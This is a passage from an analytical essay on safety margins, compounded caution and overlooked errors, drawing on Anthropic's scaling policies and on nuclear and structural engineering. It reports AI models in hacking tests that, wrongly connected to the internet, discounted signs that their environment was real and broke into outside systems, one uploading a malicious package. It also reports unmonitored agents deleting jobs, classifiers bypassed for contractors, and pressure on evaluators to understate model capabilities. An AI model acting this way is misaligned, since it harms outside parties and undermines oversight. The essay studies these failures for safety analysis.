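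Even so, the trial is much closer to the real danger than the evidence Anthropic had when it released Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons, with or without an unprotected version of Claude. Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out, for example because they can't keep cells alive.

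Anthropic has since become more worried about its strongest models. In June 2026, it thought that Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, could give limited help to people who could not make such weapons themselves, though it was uncertain. It was less sure about Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make weapons. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. It judged that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

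By September, the summary of the test report on Mythos 5.1 was firmer about known weapons: Anthropic wrote that it judged the model able to help someone with basic training make one. In the detailed assessment, Anthropic had assumed this only as a precaution, so someone who reads just the summary could easily mistake the assumption for a finding. Anthropic was now unsure about novel weapons, as it had earlier been about known ones.

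### What the policy achieved and what it may have displaced

Karnofsky believes that without something very like the old policy, Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects. Researchers made the constitutional classifiers a priority largely because of the policy. Other teams had to fit the classifiers into the company's systems, keep their costs down, handle customer complaints about false alarms, decide who should be exempt, and make sure partners offering the models ran the same safeguards.

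Most of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by management gave them a reason to cooperate. The goal also made the safeguards harder to weaken later. When someone proposed a change, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain it in the next update of its public report.

Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Karnofsky published his account, was more skeptical. He estimated in a reply that people could jailbreak almost any model with about 10 hours of work, which would barely delay anyone serious about building a weapon. But Habryka said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question, and Karnofsky's claim covered only a few specially protected subjects.

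The effect on security was more mixed. ASL-3 drew much of Anthropic's effort toward a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights take up a lot of storage, so a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. Karnofsky thinks this was a good bet, but he worries that Anthropic underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

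Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier goal in mind, which the company would probably have met without limiting the flow of data.

Karnofsky claims only that ordinary security may have improved less than it could have, not that it got worse. Nichols and Zeckhauser had a similar concern about chemicals, but they blamed exaggerated risk estimates for misdirecting money. Karnofsky instead blames a demanding goal that people could most easily pursue through a few prominent measures.

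### Pressure on the findings

People generally understood the next level of the old policy to require Anthropic to protect a model's weights even from government-backed hackers once the model could help create novel weapons or dramatically speed up AI research. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such a model within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Teams could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't have to meet the standard soon.

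But Anthropic also had to decide whether its models had crossed those thresholds. Deciding that one had could be extremely damaging for the company, and because of the grey zone, Karnofsky expected little public benefit from it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

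This is evidence of pressure, not of false reports, and it comes from someone who had argued for a new policy for a year. Still, the account is more believable because few companies would volunteer that their staff felt pushed toward reassuring conclusions.

Karnofsky complains about rigid and burdensome requirements. He doesn't describe several cautious estimates being multiplied together, so his account is only indirect evidence about compounded conservatism. Stacked margins are still relevant to his complaint because they make a requirement take effect earlier, when the danger is lower and the burden is harder to justify. Staff have more reason to look for a way around a rule if it would halt their company's work over a risk they consider small.

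The two levels of Anthropic's policy allow a rough comparison, since doubt alone was enough to require action at both. At one level, acting meant adding classifiers and security controls, and Anthropic did so before it was sure they were necessary. At the other, acting could have meant a long pause, and Karnofsky reports that there was pressure to find models safe. This is what one would expect if the burden of acting explained the difference, but it doesn't prove that it did, because the evidence about the models also differed.

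### How shading uses up a margin

This pressure can affect an estimate even when everyone is honest. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80, and a strict policy halts development at 60 to leave a margin of 20 points. The evaluators have to decide how to grade half-right answers, how many attempts to allow, which prompts to use, and how much to add for later improvements. Each decision could reasonably move the score by 5 points. If the model's full ability is 75 and the evaluators choose the lower-scoring option all four times, they report 55 and development continues.

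A policy with half the margin might have worked better. If it set the trigger at 70 and required only stronger monitoring, the evaluators would have less reason to understate the score. They would report 75, and the safeguards would go into effect. The stricter policy nominally has a margin of 20 points, but the evaluators have used up all of it by understating the score.

Shading compounds the same way caution does. In the earlier example with four uncertain factors, a team that chooses the 25th percentile instead of the median roughly halves its figure, a difference well within the range of honest disagreement. If all four teams do this, the product falls to about a fifteenth of the best estimate. Someone who checked each figure separately would probably find nothing wrong.

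If managers suspect that evaluators are shading their estimates, they may widen the margin to compensate. The requirement then takes effect even earlier, which gives evaluators more reason to shade. Evaluators who don't shade end up with estimates that are far too cautious, so the policy is hardest on the most honest teams.

AI evaluations leave plenty of room for this because they depend so much on judgment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons rests mostly on sessions in which people tried to get useful help from the model. The model failed to provide good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These criteria are sensible, but no clear score separates well-calibrated advice from poorly calibrated advice.

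A developer can also change the threshold instead of the estimate. Anthropic's February 2026 policy set the threshold for novel weapons at significant help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a website that tracks companies' terms, the May version sets it at the ability to functionally replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, which may be right, since the new wording is more specific. But Anthropic was already finding this threshold harder to judge, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the new wording changed the result.

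### The case for keeping the commitment

Anthropic's February 2026 policy dealt with the pressure by no longer implying that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Karnofsky expected this to make its new risk reports more honest, because Anthropic could describe a high risk without having to stop work. He also wanted safety goals to be ambitious but achievable, and gave the example of a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record.

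Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, and that a report that admits to a high risk and then justifies the release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

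Anthropic has already lost some trust because of the change. The old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. But Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression. Habryka recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

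Even so, Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the new policy. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They think that if Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if the models added a lot. That would have been another form of shading, so keeping the strict rule wouldn't necessarily have preserved the margin.

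The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the new policy would automatically stop a release. Anthropic has to make a strong argument that a model is safe enough, but it also judges whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz agrees with Karnofsky that a report is more likely to be honest and complete if it can't block a release, but he worries that decision-makers may then be free to ignore it.

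He also endorses another critic's point that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure abilities accurately when the result might force a pause, its attempt to regulate itself has failed. This seems the best reply to Karnofsky. Pressure on evaluators is a reason to give the measurement to someone who wouldn't be hurt by a pause, and a developer could do that while keeping the requirement to pause. Karnofsky wanted outside review too, but considered it experimental and hard to arrange, partly because many potential reviewers have ties to Anthropic or its staff. The February policy required it only for extremely capable models, though the company aimed to start sooner. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic could do more to help create suitable organizations, and that until these existed it would be "grading its own homework".

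Anthropic provided a partial test on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that its shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

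In February, Karnofsky predicted that a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". Investors evidently didn't see Anthropic that way, although six weeks is far less than the years he had in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

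The delay is evidence against the claim that a developer will slow down only if a rule forces it to. The critics' main worry remains, because Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay. One commenter on the announcement wondered whether the company had simply finished training one set of models and was between cycles. Anthropic will also decide for itself whether to extend the delay, which it has said it may do if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

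## Errors that no margin was sized for

Shading uses up a margin that covers the right quantity, but some dangers don't depend on that quantity. In the earlier example with four uncertain factors, a developer multiplied the number of misuse attempts by three probabilities and expected 0.0074 serious incidents a year. Suppose the developer overlooked model theft, which adds another 0.05 incidents a year. The true total is then 0.0574. Halving the safeguards' miss rate lowers it only to 0.0537, because a thief can run the model without safeguards.

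If the developer had multiplied the 95th percentiles instead, it would have got 0.72, far above the true total. A high estimate protects people only through what the developer does in response, so this one would not cover every risk the developer forgot, though the developer might think it did. The estimate would lead the developer to strengthen the safeguards, or perhaps to withhold the model from the public, but neither step would stop someone from stealing the model from the company's servers.

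### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. They point out that a safety calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

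where P(X | A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that chance is 1 in a million. There is also a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The sound case contributes about 1 in a million to the total and the flawed case contributes 10 in a million.

| | Risk if sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk, per million |
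|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| Calculated risk cut tenfold | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 |
| Flaw half as likely | 1 in a million | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 6 |
| Separate safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |

Cutting the calculated risk tenfold could be very expensive and would lower the total risk by only 8%. Conservative inputs don't help much either. An analyst who inflated the calculated risk fivefold to be safe would report 5 in a million, still less than half the total. Ord and colleagues conclude that for threats like these, "it is not enough to make conservative estimates".

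An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Even the highest, most cautious figure in their range was only about half the true yield, because the range covered only the reactions they had thought of.

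Serious flaws in scientific papers are common enough to matter, and longer arguments are more likely to contain one. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. A 1999 analysis put the chance that an American particle collider would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3%.

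That analysis wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed the flaw. The corrected risk estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed.

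Nobody knows that figure precisely, but the formula is still useful as a test, even if a skeptic could object that it replaces one doubtful number with three. Anyone who claims that a risk is below 1 in a million, and admits a 1% chance of a flaw in the argument, is also claiming that the risk would be below 1 in 10,000 if the argument failed, and should be able to say why. A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than calculated, but a risk calculated to be close to zero can't be much lower.

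For the same reason, the correction matters only for very low estimates. It would barely change a calculated risk of 10%. But a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that its collider would cause a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that with such figures, a mistake in the estimate is far more likely than the disaster. AI developers rarely publish numbers like this, but a rating of "very low" also depends on a sound argument.

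A second argument can reduce the problem if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. CERN's black-hole analysis used three arguments, each intended to hold if the previous one failed. The last was that any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. As with stacked monitors, a third argument adds little if one mistaken assumption could defeat all three.

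### Why structures fail

Structural engineers have counted how often failures come from outside the calculation. Matousek and Schneider (1976), in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, a Swiss investigation of structural safety, collected 800 cases of damage, most of it short of collapse. For 723 of them, they recorded whether the people involved had considered the influence that set off the damage:

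| Treatment of the influence that started the damage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody considered it | 26% |
| Considered incorrectly | 26% |
| Considered insufficiently | 16% |
| Considered, and the risk accepted | 22% |
| Unknown | 10% |

In 68% of cases, then, someone had overlooked or misjudged the cause. A larger safety factor might have helped where people had underestimated a load, but it would have been much less likely to help where they had not considered the cause at all.

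*Design of safe timber structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007), a review of failure surveys that includes these figures, also reports an investigation by Walker. Walker judged that larger safety factors could not have prevented 90% of the main causes of failure. The most common cause, at 36%, was that people misunderstood the loads or how the structure would behave. Unfavorable variation in the loads, which partial factors for loads are meant to cover, was not the main cause of any of the failures.

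Errors in design or construction can erase a generous safety margin. In 2003, the roof of a hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, collapsed two weeks after the hall opened. It was carrying about 50 kg of snow per square meter, though the Finnish code required it to carry 200 kg. The design was strong enough on paper, but the builders had installed only 7 of the 33 steel dowels in the joint that failed first. An arena roof in Denmark fell the same winter with no snow on it, mainly because of errors in the structural analysis.

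Frühwald and colleagues warn that the data in these surveys are incomplete and biased, since the people involved often want to hide their mistakes, and Matousek and Schneider's cases came from insurance companies. The surveys also leave out every failure that a margin prevented. Suppose that without safety factors, 1,000 structures would fail from bad luck with loads and materials and 90 from gross errors. If safety factors prevent 990 of the 1,000, errors will cause 90% of the remaining failures, even though the factors prevented most of the failures that would have occurred. Walker's 90% is therefore a reason to expect little from *larger* factors, but it doesn't show that engineers could safely use smaller ones.

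Even so, other investigators have found the same pattern. *Causes of structural failures with steel structures* (2017) draws on more than 400 collapses, incidents and cases of serious damage, and attributes them most often to gross human error rather than the normal variations that designers allow for. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much emphasis on partial factors hides this risk. Checking is the more obvious remedy. In Jyväskylä, having an inspector count the dowels would have done more good than having the designer specify a few extra. Matousek and Schneider concluded that effective control could have prevented many of the cases they studied, according to Terwel, Boot and Nelisse in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*.

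### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic had a failure of this kind with its biological-weapons classifiers. In August 2026, it disclosed that the classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first switched the classifiers on, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

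Anthropic had adopted the classifiers without proof of danger and had accepted false alarms to reduce misses. These margins did not apply to the contractors, because their traffic carried a flag, intended only for internal use, that turned the classifiers off. The flag also turned off logging, so their exchanges never reached anyone who might have reviewed them. One setting therefore disabled both blocking and later review, which were nominally two layers of protection.

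The total miss rate has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula. Suppose the classifiers miss 1% of the harmful requests they check, and 1% of all harmful requests arrive by a route without classifiers. The total miss rate is 0.99 × 1% + 1% × 100%, or about 2%. If engineers cut the classifiers' miss rate to 0.1%, the total falls only to about 1.1%. If attackers discover the unfiltered route and send all their harmful requests through it, the total miss rate is 100%, however good the classifiers are.

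Screening the contractors could have been another barrier, but Anthropic left it to outside vendors. Many of these vendors could not have kept out even the less sophisticated attackers the classifiers were supposed to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of them, for example as a red-teamer.

Afterwards, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from other sources. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

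This is fairly reassuring, but the review was weakest against the danger Anthropic itself describes. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would leave transcripts that look like red-teaming. By subtraction, there were 378 of those, and staff read 30. Even if none of the 30 was a problem, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of problem transcripts among the rest would be nearly one in ten. Staff would also have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

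Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The main protection was probably that very few people want to build such a weapon, and any contractor who did would have had no particular reason to think the filters were off. These circumstances limited the potential harm, but Anthropic had not designed them and couldn't rely on them to last.

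The company's previous risk report, from February 2026, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so a wider margin on anything in that report would not have covered them. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the biological risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In the formula's terms, this is a higher chance that Anthropic's other safety arguments are flawed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect many exchanges before anyone finds them.

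### Tests with a way out

The other case began with tests of how well Claude models can hack. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models broke into real outside systems during these tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

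The testers had guarded against a different error, underestimating what a model could do. They used versions with reduced safeguards, a standard way to make an evaluation more conservative. This is safe only if the model can't reach anything real. Once the isolation failed, the reduced safeguards made the incidents more likely. Adding a margin to the test scores, however large, would not have made anyone outside the test safer.

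The misconfiguration also weakened the models' own restraint. The testers believed the environment was closed and told the models so, which gave the models a reason to carry on. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behavior misaligned. A better-behaved model might have stopped despite what the testers had said.

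Mowshowitz counts 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended internet access. When he wrote, three of these were known to have involved break-ins, or about one in 47,000. This low rate seems to be the main reason the harm was limited. The models were also trying to complete their assigned tasks, not to do as much damage as possible. Neither fact limited how bad the harm could have been. Ten times as many runs would probably have led to about ten times as many break-ins, and a single break-in could have been much worse.

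Monitoring didn't catch the incidents. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the open connections and the break-ins only when it reviewed old tests on a large scale, after OpenAI's models had broken out of their own tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the incidents took place in environments run by outside testers. Anthropic now wants any outside group that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to follow certain agreed practices, and it has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents. These changes address the route the models took, which a more cautious score could not have done.

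Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic believed its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but made the change because of uncertainty. It was reasonable to allow for a flaw in the arguments without first finding one.

### What spare strength can absorb

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that margins can help even against dangers their designers didn't foresee. They see probability calculations and safety factors as complementary. Calculations are better for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure achieves. But most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure, and safety factors are indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful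 probability.

Spare strength protects against such dangers because it works regardless of what causes the load to rise or the strength to fall. In the earlier comparison of a floor and a roof, the floor had a safety factor of 2, and calibration to a common reliability target would have removed "excess" strength and lowered the factor to 1.7. Suppose that a leak rots the floor until it has lost 45% of its strength, and that the calibration didn't include this leak because nobody anticipated it. The floor can still hold 1.1 times its average load with the original factor, but only 0.94 times that load with the calibrated one, so the calibrated floor collapses.

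Evidence from construction suggests that margins can absorb errors they weren't sized for, at least modest ones. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate that the Dutch building industry makes 20,000 mistakes a year, while the three databases they studied contain 741 cases from more than 20 years. The databases miss many failures, and builders correct many mistakes in time, but spare strength probably absorbs a good share of the rest. It can also give people time to prop up a structure that cracks before it falls. Fraczek (1979), in *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors*, reported 275 errors in North American concrete structures, of which 39 led to collapse and 172 to visible trouble such as cracks, leaks or sagging.

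An AI safeguard can have spare strength in this sense. A classifier that blocks requests well short of the dangerous ones may stop a disguise its designers didn't anticipate, because the disguised request still looks slightly suspicious. But this works only while the classifier is running. If the contractors' requests never reach it, it blocks none of them at any setting. Likewise, an unnecessarily strong firewall doesn't help if someone has connected the test network around it. A bypassed safeguard is more like the roof in Jyväskylä than the rotten floor, though the roof still had 7 of its 33 dowels.

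These failures may also produce no visible warning signs. Anthropic discovered one group of unmonitored agents on its own computers because the agents had deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. But the contractor traffic caused no visible damage, and the flag had switched off the records that might have revealed it.

A wide margin between what a model can do and what an attacker needs would have helped whatever the route. If a model can't give serious help with a weapon, it matters much less who talks to it without a filter. Such a margin may have limited the harm early in the eleven months. But it narrows with each more capable model, and developers don't control how fast. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw on the same platforms and gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview,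 then among Anthropic's most capable, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

If a safeguard is either present or absent, a developer needs to check that it is present. Any outgoing traffic on a supposedly closed network is a warning sign, and an alarm could have stopped the hacking tests at the first connection. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether it or the testing company Irregular had noticed such traffic before July 23, and complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not answered.

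A developer could compare the number of exchanges its models handled with the number the classifiers checked. If the models handled a billion exchanges in a month and the classifiers checked 990 million, someone has to account for the other 10 million. This comparison could have exposed the contractor platforms, which a review of known risks would have missed because nobody had listed them.

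## Setting one margin for the whole system

A developer that has confirmed its safeguards are running still has to decide how cautious to be overall, and it could leave that choice to the people who decide on the release. Evaluators, monitoring teams and threat analysts would each report a best estimate, a range around it, and the doubts that the range covers. Someone would combine these, allowing for errors that could affect several estimates at once. The people deciding on the release would then apply a single margin that they had set in advance. In the example with four uncertain factors, that margin was the requirement to be 95% confident of fewer than 0.1 serious incidents a year.

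An evaluator who thinks a test understates a model's ability would still correct the score and give a range for the remaining error. She wouldn't add a safety margin on top, because someone else would decide how large it should be.

### From Appendix K to best estimates

US nuclear regulators made a similar change in 1988. It concerned accidents in which a pipe breaks, the reactor loses its cooling water, and the metal tubes around the fuel overheat. Since 1974, the rules had required operators to show by calculation that emergency cooling would keep the tubes below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Appendix K to the rules set cautious assumptions, such as that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that the fuel would give off 20% more heat after shutdown than an industry standard predicted.

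These assumptions made up for large gaps in knowledge, which researchers spent the following years filling with experiments. The experiments showed that Appendix K calculations considerably overestimated the temperatures, and the excess caution restricted how some plants could run. The 1988 rule let operators use realistic calculations instead, provided they estimated the uncertainty and showed a "high level of probability" that the temperature would stay below the limit. Under guidance issued the next year, a probability of 95% was enough. Operators could also keep using Appendix K.

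Simulating an accident took a lot of computing time, so operators needed to find the 95th percentile from few runs. The statistician Samuel Wilks had published a suitable method in 1941. The operator picks random values for all the uncertain inputs, runs the simulation, repeats this *n* times, and takes the highest temperature. That temperature is too low only if every run falls below the true 95th percentile. Each run has a 95% chance of doing so, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95ⁿ. This chance is 5.1% with 58 runs and 4.8% with 59, so 59 runs satisfy what engineers call the 95/95 criterion, which requires the result to cover at least 95% of possible outcomes with 95% confidence.

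The number 59 doesn't depend on how many inputs there are or on the shape of their distributions, but using it assumes that the operator draws the inputs from the right distributions and models the relationships between them correctly.

The highest of 59 runs also tends to overshoot the true 95th percentile. In the four-factor example, it would typically be about 0.09 incidents a year, more than three times the true value of 0.027. A developer can avoid this by estimating the percentile from 100,000 runs, which take a computer only a moment. The 59-run criterion is more useful when each trial is hard to run. For example, if a monitor catches all of 59 realistic harmful requests, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate on such requests is below 5%.

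Nuclear engineers had advantages that AI developers lack. They asked a narrow question about physical processes they could reproduce in experiments. They also didn't rely on the percentile alone, because regulators kept the 2,200°F limit and the requirement that emergency cooling work even if one component fails.

### Dividing the margin among four factors

Teams sometimes need their own figures, such as a miss rate to design for. A developer can work backward from the overall margin to get these figures, using the same sensitivity factors that structural engineers use. If four independent factors are equally uncertain, each has a sensitivity factor of 1/√4, or 0.5. The normal score for the 95th percentile is 1.645, so each team sets its factor 0.5 × 1.645 = 0.82 standard deviations above the median, at about the 79th percentile.

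| | Median | 79th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse attempts a year | 10 | 23 | 52 |
| Chance the model's help is decisive | 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.10 |
| Safeguards' miss rate | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Chance that harm follows | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| **Product** | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.72 |

With the same overall goal of 95% confidence, the developer estimates 0.027 incidents a year instead of 0.72. This is below the limit of 0.1, so the model passes. Someone who reviewed only the monitoring team's figure might call it lax, because there is a one-in-five chance that the true miss rate is higher, but that figure is only one of four inputs to the calculation.

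The shares change with the uncertainty. In the second row of the next table, the log standard deviation is 2 for the number of attempts and 0.1 for each of the other factors.

| Case | Percentile for attempts | Percentile for each other factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally uncertain and independent | 79th | 79th | 0.027 |
| Attempts far more uncertain than the rest | 95th | 53rd | 0.027 |
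| Equally uncertain, correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 90th | 90th | 0.18 |

When the number of attempts accounts for most of the uncertainty, almost all of the margin should go to that estimate, and the other teams should use figures close to their best estimates. Each factor needs a larger margin when the factors are correlated.

A team's share can also change even if its own work has not. Suppose that, in the first case, good data on attempts reduce the log standard deviation of the attempts factor from 1 to 0.1. The overall risk at the 95th percentile falls to 0.017, but the other three teams have to move from the 79th percentile to the 83rd to match it. So it is simpler for teams to hand over their whole ranges and let one person combine them.

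Combining them doesn't always require knowing the correlation precisely. The model in the example passes if the correlation is below about 0.32 and fails if it is higher, so the developer only needs to know which side of that figure the correlation is on. If experts can't agree on that, the developer knows to study the correlation before releasing the model.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

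Choosing the factors is harder than multiplying them. Nuclear engineers did it with probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident down into smaller failures and estimates the chance of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 US study of reactor safety. The study used fault trees, which work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It also used event trees, which start with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

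Both kinds of tree require assessors to know in advance how the system can fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, consider this a poor fit for AI systems that people use for almost any purpose. The EU code calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what qualifies.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) also point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, whereas an engineer can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and transformers. They add that fine-tuning can change the network after the assessment, and that the network may fail in a way its designers never considered.

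The adapted method requires less precision. Assessors trace how a model's abilities, its knowledge and the things it can affect could each lead to harm. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each placement. This is a good answer to the objection that numbers give a false impression of precision, because an assessor who can't tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance doesn't have to choose between them.

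But bands can compound too. If each of the four factors has a band one order of magnitude wide with the median in the middle, the top of each band is 3.2 times the median. The four tops multiply to 0.1 incidents a year, which is at about the 99th percentile, and the four bottoms multiply to 0.00001. An assessor who uses the tops is stacking margins again, and one who reports the full range gives an answer that spans a factor of 10,000. Someone still has to judge how likely the extremes are and whether they would occur together.

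Bayesian networks can help with that judgment. They are diagrams of uncertain quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the ones that influence it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that tests missed much of a model's ability. If they did, the developer expects 30 serious misuse attempts a year, and the model's help will be decisive in 10% of them. If they didn't, it expects 10 attempts, with decisive help in 2% of them. The expected number of attempts with decisive help is 0.8 × 10 × 2% + 0.2 × 30 × 10%, or 0.76 a year. Averaging each factor separately and multiplying the results gives only 0.50, because it ignores that both factors are higher if the tests missed much of the model's ability.

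The network is also easy to update. If users show that the model can do things the tests missed, and the developer raises the 20% to 60%, that one change corrects both factors, and the expected number rises to about 1.9. However, experts have to supply all the conditional probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues warn that well-calibrated ones are hard to get.

Attackers who adapt can make a correct estimate out of date, whichever of these methods produced it. Suppose the safeguards normally miss 5% of harmful requests, but for two weeks a year an attack that defeats them completely is in circulation. If attackers spread their attempts evenly over the year, the average miss rate is 8.7%. If they wait for such an attack and make half their attempts during those two weeks, the average is 52.5%. A developer should therefore estimate how attackers will respond to its safeguards as well as how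 the safeguards perform today, and give each estimate an expiry date.

Another proposal, Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), suggests buffers for the models that AI companies use internally, similar to those in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international Basel III rules made banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Under Mehta's proposal, models that do badly on three measures would need stricter network isolation, slower deployment or more audits. The first measure multiplies a model's effective training compute by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and its reach. The second counts hours of expert testing and gives less weight to testers with limited access, so an hour without access to the model's internals might count as only 0.2 hours. The third scores how consistently the model behaves under attack.

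Mehta's buffers would shrink as testing improved, so a company could reduce its margin by reducing its uncertainty. But the weights are placeholders. The first measure is also another product in which caution can compound, since raising the autonomy score from 0.5 to 0.7 and the reach score from 0.2 to 0.4 nearly triples it. The buffers also serve a different purpose from a single margin over one developer's layers. Mehta calculates them for each model and adds them up across companies to detect shared dangers, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

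### Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk

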